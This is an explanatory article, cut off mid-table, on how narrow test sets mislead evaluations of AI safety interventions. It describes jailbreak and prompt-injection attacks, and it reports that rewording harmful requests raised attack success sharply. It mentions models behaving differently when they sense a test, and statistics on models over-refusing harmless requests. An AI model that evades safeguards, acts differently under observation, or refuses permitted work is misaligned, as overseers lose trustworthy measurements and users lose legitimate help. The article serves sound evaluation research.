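# How Narrow Test Sets Hide or Fake the Benefits of AI Safety Interventions

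## Safety interventions, test sets and the meaning of a measured gain

A safety intervention is any change meant to make an AI system safer, such as extra training, a monitor, a filter or a protective prompt. Researchers usually judge one by whether it improves the system's score on a test set, which is a collection of inputs with a rule for scoring the outcome. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of malicious requests on the internal states of Google's open model Gemma-3-27b. It reached 99.4% accuracy on data like its training data but caught none of the harmful requests in another standard set. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two missed similar shares of short attack prompts, 9.98% and 8.58%, but the first missed 87.88% of long ones and the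 second missed 3.03%.

A developer who tested the Gemma detector only on the data where it did well would have installed a detector that was useless on the other set. A developer who compared the Gemini designs only on short prompts would have seen little reason to choose the better design. Both test sets would have been homogeneous, meaning that their items resemble one another in topic, wording, length, format or source. A heterogeneous test set deliberately varies features that may change an intervention's effect.

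### What the interventions do

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on example conversations or on people's ratings of its answers, until it treats certain requests as harmful and declines them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) classes this as a model-level defence, along with adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks and train the model to withstand them. System-level defences add safeguards around the model without changing it.

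A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) while producing its output. Researchers collect activations for prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and fit a simple function that separates the two groups. Wang and colleagues used the last token's activations in the last layer. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model and combined information from all the tokens into one score. Probes are attractive because the model computes the activations anyway, so they add almost no computation.

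A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It can be a small model trained for the job or a large general model given written instructions. The Gemini team tried the large model and noted that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. One compromise is to run a probe on everything and send only the uncertain cases to the language model.

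Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection are a looser group because they can use any of the tools above. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the hostile instruction comes from a third party, for instance in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Besides training and filters, the defences include rewriting suspicious inputs, adding protective prompts and separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. Because an attacker may study any of these defences and look for gaps, researchers distinguish static attacks, fixed in advance, from adaptive attacks, revised in response to the defence under test.

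### How researchers score them

The usual measure for refusal training and attack defences is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the system to do what it should refuse. This rate depends on what counts as a success. Early studies often searched the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counted an answer without one as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked that method against human raters on answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and an uncensored model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, because many of the answers it counted as successes were vague or incoherent. Their own scorer gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is.

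Better automated judges still disagree with one another. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million model outputs and found that they differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. A defence often changes the style of a model's answers, and a judge that misreads the new style can report a gain or loss when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Attacks on agents can be measured more reliably. *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated workplace for testing prompt injection, uses a program to check the tool calls and the final state of the environment, so an attack counts as successful only if the forbidden action took place.

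Probes and safety classifiers score each item, and the operator chooses a threshold above which items are flagged. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items missed. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. The right balance depends on traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.7%, a million harmless requests produce 7,000 false alarms, which may be far more than the number of real attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose their thresholds.

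AUROC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how well one will work in use. Suppose every score drops by the same amount on long prompts. AUROC on long prompts stays high because their ranking hasn't changed, but a threshold set on short prompts can now miss most of the attacks. AUROC also depends on the harmless items in the test set. It will be higher if they are small talk than if they are a security student's homework questions, which are much harder to distinguish from requests for help with a cyberattack.

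Each of these measures needs harmless inputs as well as harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that refuses every prompt would be harmless but useless. A milder form of this problem is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models of that period and found a correlation of 0.89 between their ranking by refusal of toxic prompts and their ranking by over-refusal. Models that looked safer therefore tended to refuse more harmless requests too.

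### What a claim of effectiveness asserts

"The filter works" is a claim about a difference. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change to a model's training as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. A safety intervention needs the same subtraction and one thing more, a statement of which inputs the average runs over. Let Y₁(x) be 1 if the system behaves as it should on input x with the intervention and 0 if it does not, and let Y₀(x) be the same for the system without it. The effect over a population of inputs P is

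Δ(P) = average over x in P of [Y₁(x) − Y₀(x)].

A test set gives an estimate of Δ for the population its items represent, which may not be the P in the claim. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explicitly makes the usual statistical assumption that test questions are drawn from a larger, unseen population. Its formulas estimate the error due to random sampling, but they can't show whether that population resembles the requests a deployed system receives. Researchers call data in-distribution when it comes from the same kind of source as the training data and out-of-distribution when it comes from a different kind. A detector's in-distribution score measures only how well it handles the first kind, which is the easier test.

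A false gain is an improvement measured on a narrow test set that is absent or much smaller on the inputs the claim is about. Whether a gain is false therefore depends on the claim. The Gemma probe's 99.4% result is correct for the two datasets that supplied its training and test items, but it is a false gain when offered as evidence that the probe detects harmful requests in general.

A hidden gain is a real improvement that a test set misses because it lacks the inputs where the improvement occurs. For example, the better Gemini probe's advantage was 1.4 percentage points on short attacks and about 85 on long ones. Hidden gains probably get less attention than false ones, if only because researchers tend to drop a method that shows no benefit on the usual test set.

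Leaving the population vague also makes it harder to compare numbers across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that measure different things. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that such a rate depends on the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, as well as on the model. Changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

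### The ways in which a test set can vary

"Diverse" by itself says little about a test set, because there are at least eight separate things to vary.

- **Topic** is the kind of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment or weapons.
- **Wording** covers vocabulary, grammar and tone. The same request can be blunt, polite or roundabout.
- **Language** is the neglected one. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found 113 of them to be in English only.
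- **Length** runs from one sentence to the contents of several code repositories. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini study averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
- **Number of turns** matters because a conversation can start innocently and show its purpose only several messages later.
- **Interface** is the setting in which the model works: a plain chat window, or an agent with tools, files and a browser.
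- **Attack family** separates plain requests from, say, translated ones, role-play, and text that an optimisation program has tuned against the model.
- **Data source** is whoever or whatever produced the items, be it researchers, paid crowdworkers, a template, another language model or real users.

A test set can vary widely in one respect and hardly at all in another. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts across ten categories of harm, but a single model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote the harmful originals and rewrote them into harmless look-alikes. The Gemini study's nine test conditions differ in length, number of turns, attack family and source, but every attack concerns cyber misuse. Neither choice is a mistake in itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses "content validity", a term from psychological testing, to describe whether a task covers all the important aspects of the thing measured. Which aspects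 are important depends on the intervention. For example, adding more topics while keeping every prompt short would probably not have shown a difference between the two Gemini probes.

Differences between test sets can also outweigh differences between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers six models on four benchmarks, each in four scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools. About 59% of the random variance came from changes in the models' relative standing between benchmarks, and the data did not support using a single combined safety score.

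Six test sets recur in this literature, and they differ a good deal in which strata they contain. A stratum is a group of items that share a feature, such as long prompts or attacks from one family.

| Test set | Contents | What stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 harmful requests written by a language model | Short, single-turn, English, often repetitive |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 harmful behaviours in seven topic areas, 110 of them with an image | Source: a research team wrote them with companies' usage policies as a guide |
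| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 forbidden questions in six categories, with a scorer for how useful the answer is | Every question has a checkable answer available online |
| XSTest (2023) | 250 safe prompts of ten types that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe contrasts | Each prompt is a single English sentence |
| OR-Bench (2024) | 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, about 1,000 of them hard, plus 600 toxic ones | Source: one automated pipeline |
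| AgentDojo (2024) | 97 tasks for tool-using agents and 629 security tests | Text only, with fairly simple attacks |

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can calculate what a test of a given size and make-up can reveal before anyone runs it. Kaur calculates, for example, that finding no harm in 520 prompts does little to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, because the odds in favour of the worse rate fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. Under the assumptions of that calculation, varying the prompts does not help. Theory cannot show which features of real prompts alter an intervention's effect, so researchers have to find that out empirically.

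*Intent Laundering* (2026) audits AdvBench and reports that over 45% of its items have a near-identical partner. An audit like this shows that a test set is repetitive, but not whether the repetition made any particular defence look better than it is. Answering that takes a controlled experiment, which changes one feature of the inputs, keeps the rest the same, and measures the effect again. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) does this for agents. It compares two attack surfaces (routes by which hostile text can reach the agent) across 13 models, using the same four groups of AgentDojo tasks and the same scoring. Such an experiment supports a causal conclusion about the models and features tested, but extending that conclusion to other models takes further argument.

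Re-tests by outsiders are less controlled but in one respect more informative, because the people who choose the new inputs did not build the defence. If a published gain disappears under their attacks, the original claim was too broad. It can be hard to tell why the gain disappeared, because a re-test often changes the software as well as the inputs. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable configurations, and it succeeded 71% to 85% of the time with a system prompt and 47% of the time without one.

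Observing live systems provides evidence about the population that most claims concern. This has become more important as models have changed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so good behaviour on a test may not carry over. Test sets also become outdated. The benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) knew that shifts in the data could undermine their work, yet only one reported updating a benchmark regularly. But live traffic also provides incomplete evidence, because nobody has labels for the attacks that a monitor missed, and a company can hardly switch off a safeguard for half its users to find out what would have happened without it.

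## How a narrow test set changes the measured effect: the statistics

The effect Δ(P) is an average over a population of inputs, so one can break it up by group. Suppose the inputs fall into strata, for example four families of attack. Let wₛ be the share of the population in stratum s, and dₛ the intervention's effect on inputs of that kind. Then

Δ(P) = Σ wₛ dₛ,

where the sum runs over the strata and the shares add up to 1. A test set has its own shares, vₛ, and its score estimates Σ vₛ dₛ. Leaving sampling error aside, the measured effect is off by

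Σ (vₛ − wₛ) dₛ.

In a homogeneous test set, one stratum has a share near 1 and the others have shares near 0, so the measured effect is almost entirely the effect in that stratum. If the intervention works equally well in every stratum, the error is zero regardless of the shares, but a researcher can't use a narrow test set to check whether it does.

Few developers choose the shares deliberately; they average over the prompts they have. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that such prompts are generally not a random sample of the inputs that matter, which vary by use. They also found that models' performance is correlated across prompts, and that accounting for this correlation can change the models' ranking on major benchmarks.

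### A false gain and a hidden gain in numbers

Suppose a defence cuts attack success from 40% to 2% in one of four attack families and does nothing in the other three. A researcher who tests only that family finds a gain of 38 percentage points. A test that weights the families equally gives 0.25 × 38 + 0.75 × 0 = 9.5 points. Adding ten thousand prompts from the same family would only narrow the error bars around 38.

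Even 9.5 may overstate the benefit, because attackers choose how often to use each family and can change the mix. Suppose all four families start at a 40% success rate and an attacker tries each of them once, with independent outcomes. The defence lowers the chance of at least one success only from 87% to 79%. An attacker who knows which family the defence covers will avoid it.

Suppose an intervention halves attack success everywhere. Direct harmful requests succeed 4% of the time without it and 2% with it, while reworded requests succeed 60% and 30% of the time. A test of 100 direct prompts would then produce about four successes without the intervention and two with it. If the two runs use separate samples of prompts, the protected system will look no better than the unprotected one about 27% of the time by chance. Running the same 100 prompts through both versions helps. But even if the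 intervention stops two attacks and lets no new ones through, the only evidence for it is two changed results, and if it had no effect, two changes would both be improvements one time in four.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for how many independent items such a comparison needs. With the customary 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

n ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²,

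where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single item. For the direct requests, δ is 0.02 and V is 0.058 with separate samples, so each version needs about 1,140 prompts. Using the same prompts for both can bring this down to about 385 at best. For the reworded requests about 40 prompts are enough. A hundred of them would show the 30-point drop with a margin of error of about 13 points.

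### Floors and ceilings

The intervention reduced failures by the same proportion on both kinds of request. The direct prompts hid this effect because the system already refused nearly all of them, and a failure rate can't fall below zero. Statisticians call this a floor effect. It matters more as models improve, because a prompt set that once produced many failures may now produce almost none, even without the intervention.

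A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of a single attack attempt from 60% to 20%, but the test counts a prompt as broken if any of 20 independent attempts succeeds. The score falls only from practically 100% to 98.8%, even though the defence has removed two thirds of the risk per attempt.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index of how far a benchmark has lost its power to separate the leading models. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. With n items in the test set, they take the standard error of the gap to be

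SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ],

and define the saturation index as exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when it is large.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which counts as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9. A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items.

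The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, where the textbook formula divides by n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For a 400-item test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the index is 0.93 with √n and 0.24 with n. When they switched to n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the number of benchmarks above any threshold.

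Most of the 60 test capabilities such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge. There is less evidence on safety tests, but it is similar. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HELM Safety, a suite of safety datasets that yields a single overall score. Three of the four datasets that might plausibly measure harmful refusal are saturated, and an average over the whole suite can hide that saturation.

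Test runs can still be useful after scores saturate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of correctly solved tasks can predict how a model will do on harder ones. When a language model compared transcripts in pairs, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the saturated scores alone. But the method failed in some periods, notably when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. These were capability tests, and it is an open question whether transcripts of refused requests would be as informative.

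### Near-duplicates and the effective sample size

Sample-size formulas assume that items are independent, but test sets often contain clusters of related items, such as variants of a template or paraphrases of one request. A system that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next.

The cost of this is easy to derive. Take n items in clusters of size m. Let every score have variance σ², let any two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and let scores in different clusters be uncorrelated. The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². Each item contributes its own variance, σ², and a covariance of ρσ² with each of its m − 1 neighbours. Adding up over n items gives

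Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey sampling. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would provide as much information as the n items in the test set.

Suppose a set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, consisted of 52 clusters of ten with ρ = 0.8. The design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 520 prompts would give about as much information as 63 independent prompts. Adding more variants to each cluster would hardly help, because the effective size can't exceed 52/0.8 = 65. Getting much more information would require more clusters. The cluster size and ρ are illustrative. The near-duplicates already reported for AdvBench show that it has clusters, but not how strongly the outcomes within them agree.

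A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for items made from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per underlying rule, reports correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models. Its design effect is about 40, which leaves an effective sample of about 130 questions. The margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

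Some kinds of cluster matter far less than others, because items that share a source aren't always redundant. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two cases. The first was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template, which Qiu ran on the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The second was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Across 129 submitted systems, the typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.04, and much of that reflected differences in difficulty.

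Clustering is hard to correct for afterwards if a test set has few sources. The usual remedy is to resample whole sources and measure how much the score varies. When Qiu drew all 40 coding tasks from one repository, the intervals from this method never contained the true score. A test set from one source contains no information about how much sources differ, so that information has to come from other data.

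Tests of attacks on language models have the same problem. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and estimated how many independent groups there were. Their main test ran four attack sets from Garak, a tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models, on two small, older models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Across these sets, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

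The correction also changed the average success rates. In one attack family, the unweighted rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. When the researchers gave each group of prompts equal weight, the rates were 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference between the models had come from a few large groups. Equal weighting is still a choice, and real attacks may not be spread across the groups evenly or in proportion to the original prompt counts.

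For a safety intervention, the correlation that matters is between the differences, meaning whether prompts in the same cluster gain or lose together. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures this for neighbouring pairs of leading models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with 14 subjects. The test was too small to separate four of nine pairs when questions were treated as independent, and six when clustering by subject was taken into account. For one pair, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621. Such checks are unusual. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

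### When a test finds no failures

Clustering matters most when a run has no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For 520 independent prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. If those prompts carry only as much information as 63 independent ones, the bound rises to about 4.7%. A developer who reported 0.6% would then understate the highest failure rate consistent with the data by a factor of about eight.

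Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into this formula gives only a first approximation, because the design effect describes variances rather than the chance of seeing no failures. It is better to model the correlated outcomes directly with a beta-binomial distribution. For this example, that gives a bound of about 3.5%, which is lower than 4.7% but still six times the figure for independent prompts.

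### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

The strata so far were specified in advance. But training a model or detector can create a stratum that nobody anticipated, because the system learns a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but not elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Sorting by position and sorting by shape both fit the training data, and any test data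 from the same source, perfectly, so testing on such data can't show which rule the network learned.

The same paper gives examples from real applications. An image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and much worse on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove opportunities for such shortcuts.

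A safety filter can go wrong in the same way. Imagine one that flags any request containing a certain trigger word. Requests fall into four groups:

| | Contains the trigger word | Lacks the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Flagged, correctly | Missed |
| Harmless | Flagged, wrongly | Passed, correctly |

Suppose a filter blocks every request that contains a certain word. If all the harmful test items come from a source that uses the word and all the harmless ones from a source that doesn't, the filter's accuracy is 100%. If the test set has equal numbers of harmful items with the word, harmful items without it, harmless items with it and harmless items without it, accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The narrow set overstates the filter's benefit in two ways, because it leaves out both the attacks that the filter misses and the harmless requests that it blocks.

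Refusal training can produce this pattern without anyone writing a keyword rule. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to refuse in response to cues in the training prompts, including harmless phrases as well as harmful content, so they also refuse innocent requests that contain those phrases. Training that takes these cues into account gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

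Medical imaging shows how an average can hide a subgroup of this kind. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without one.

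About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had chest drains, so they dominated the average. Detecting these cases mattered least, because doctors had already found and treated the condition. Safety testing has a fairly similar problem. Public prompt sets contain many well-known, blunt attacks, which developers have probably already dealt with.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subgroups automatically, by clustering the model's internal representations and comparing error rates between clusters. This worked on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one. But the clusters didn't separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about in a set of bone X-rays, so failing to find a hidden subgroup with this method is weak evidence that none exists.

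### What a red-team result may claim

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its failures. Kaur's analysis of it asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind, given how rare the harm is. It compares two hypotheses: that the system produces harm at rate p, and that an improvement has brought the rate down to p/2. A clean run on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worse rate by

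[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Each prompt multiplies the odds by roughly 1 − p/2, so a harm ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts each claim requires.

| What a clean run would establish | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards the safer rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
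| A system with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If a harm occurs once in a hundred prompts, a clean run on 520 independent prompts shifts the odds about fourteenfold against the system having the problem, which is substantial evidence. But a system with a harm that occurs once in ten thousand prompts would pass the same test 95% of the time. The eight test suites Kaur reviewed have at most 2,100 items each, which is enough for common harms but far too few for rare ones.

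If clustering reduces the 520 prompts to the equivalent of 63 independent ones, the fourteenfold shift shrinks to about 1.4 by the same rough approximation as before, and the set no longer meets even the weakest standard in the table.

Showing that an intervention has reduced harm is harder than bounding the harm rate of one system. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each version of the system. With AdvBench's 520 prompts the probability is 23%, and with 400 prompts from HarmBench it is 19%. Test sets this small would therefore miss most real improvements of that size, although running the same prompts through both versions should improve the odds somewhat.

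Skilled attackers can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the unsafe system's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and the safe system's is 1 in 2,000, the same shift would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. If the campaign would break the safe system 85% of the time, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The test's value therefore depends on the difference between the two rates, not just on a high attack success rate, and estimating that difference requires trying the procedure on a system known to be unsafe. Kaur also points out that a hundred linked attempts by one expert count as a single trial, because each attempt builds on the last.

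The sample sizes in the table assume that testers wait for failures to occur. Developers with access to the model's internal probabilities may need fewer responses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the changes that safety training made to those probabilities to raise the failure rate, counts failures where they are common, and extrapolates back to the original rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled responses, it estimated failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B. Of its 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of the directly measured reference values.

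A larger sample or a more sophisticated estimator won't correct for a test set that has the wrong shares of each kind of input. Kaur notes that finding no harm on one kind of input sets no upper limit on the harm rate for another kind unless there is some reason to think the two are linked.

Theory alone cannot determine how large these errors are in practice, because the shares, the effects within strata and the correlations are inputs to the formulas. The measured correlations above range from about 0.04 to 0.9, which gives design effects of about 1.4 to 9 for clusters of ten. A value measured on one system may not apply to another, since Qiu found that the correlation within repositories varied about tenfold among systems that attempted the same coding tasks.

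## What audits of standard safety prompt sets have found

Researchers can check a test set for repetition without testing any defence on it. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter checked AdvBench and the 200 direct requests in HarmBench this way. They also examined the wording of the requests, which affects how hard the requests are to refuse.

### Near-identical prompts

Golchin and Wetter used a small public language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A prompt counted as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were duplicates. At 0.99, where prompts are nearly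 identical, over 11% were duplicates.

Similarity thresholds are conventions, and one-sentence harmful requests will be somewhat alike whatever threshold is used. The researchers therefore ran the same check on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They cut it down to the size of each safety set, because an item in a larger set is more likely to have a near match. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the arithmetic problems. This comparison doesn't control for subject. Two arithmetic problems can require the same calculation and still have dissimilar embeddings because one is about apples and the other about trains.

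HarmBench had a much smaller share of duplicates than AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of an equally large set of arithmetic problems. When the researchers later kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, using a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 prompts to 207, but HarmBench kept all 200. These figures imply that HarmBench's duplicates all fall between the two thresholds, so whether it has a duplication problem depends on the threshold chosen, while AdvBench has one at every threshold they tried. If the prompts in each AdvBench group always succeeded or failed together, AdvBench's effective sample size would be at most 207, and lower if a few groups are very large.

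Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a company that sells data for training and testing AI models, so their employer benefits if free public test sets look poor. But others have made similar complaints. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Another said that most of the harmful actions in the public BeaverTails set are rewordings of one another. Beyer and colleagues cite HarmfulQA, where 20 prompts share one template.

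The amount of repetition found also depends on how it is measured. The audit in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compares queries by the eight-character strings they share. At a threshold of 0.8, it found 38 of 200 queries redundant, all from one of the set's four sources. Treating all 200 as independent would make error bars too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. This is a mild problem, but comparing characters can miss paraphrases, so there may be fewer than 162 distinct queries.

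### Alarming words

Golchin and Wetter also counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many of them name a crime or state a bad intention, for instance by mentioning a wish not to get caught. The researchers argue that real attackers rarely write like this because it makes a refusal more likely. They measured how common such language is in the test sets but not in real attacks, so their claim about real attackers is a judgement.

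Some test sets contain alarming language because of how their builders chose the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, report that prompts in one set, HarmEval, had to score at least 0.7 on an older toxicity classifier. That rule favours requests that sound toxic and can exclude harmful requests that are worded politely.

Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests to remove the alarming language but keep the same aim. Average attack success across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. The rewriting changed more than individual words, so removing the alarming words may not explain the whole increase.

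An audit can't establish that the safety gains developers have reported on these sets were false. Golchin and Wetter tested the ten models only as released, and versions without safety training might have complied with even more of the rewritten requests. Duplicate prompts don't prove that a gain was false either, because they don't bias the estimate if a defence works equally well on every group of prompts.

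### Whether different benchmarks measure different things

Developers often report results on several benchmarks, which would help if each one measured something different. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended using measurement theory to connect them with what they are supposed to measure. One tool from measurement theory is item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Applied to benchmarks, it treats each language model as a test-taker and each prompt as an exam question.

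Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight benchmarks and 192 models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used the two-parameter version, in which the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit above that passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 95% of the time when a is 3. For a model one unit below, the figures are 27% and 5%. An item that every model passes doesn't help estimate ability, even if it looks alarming, so the researchers removed items on which all models had the same result.

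Within every benchmark, the discrimination parameter (*a*) was roughly ten times as high for the most discriminating items as for the least discriminating. Testers can use such differences to save money. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), choosing items adaptively cut some tests to about a hundredth of their length.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks separately. They then used factor analysis to look for a few unobserved factors that could explain the correlations between these abilities. For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

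| Factor | Benchmarks | How they are scored |
|---|---|---|
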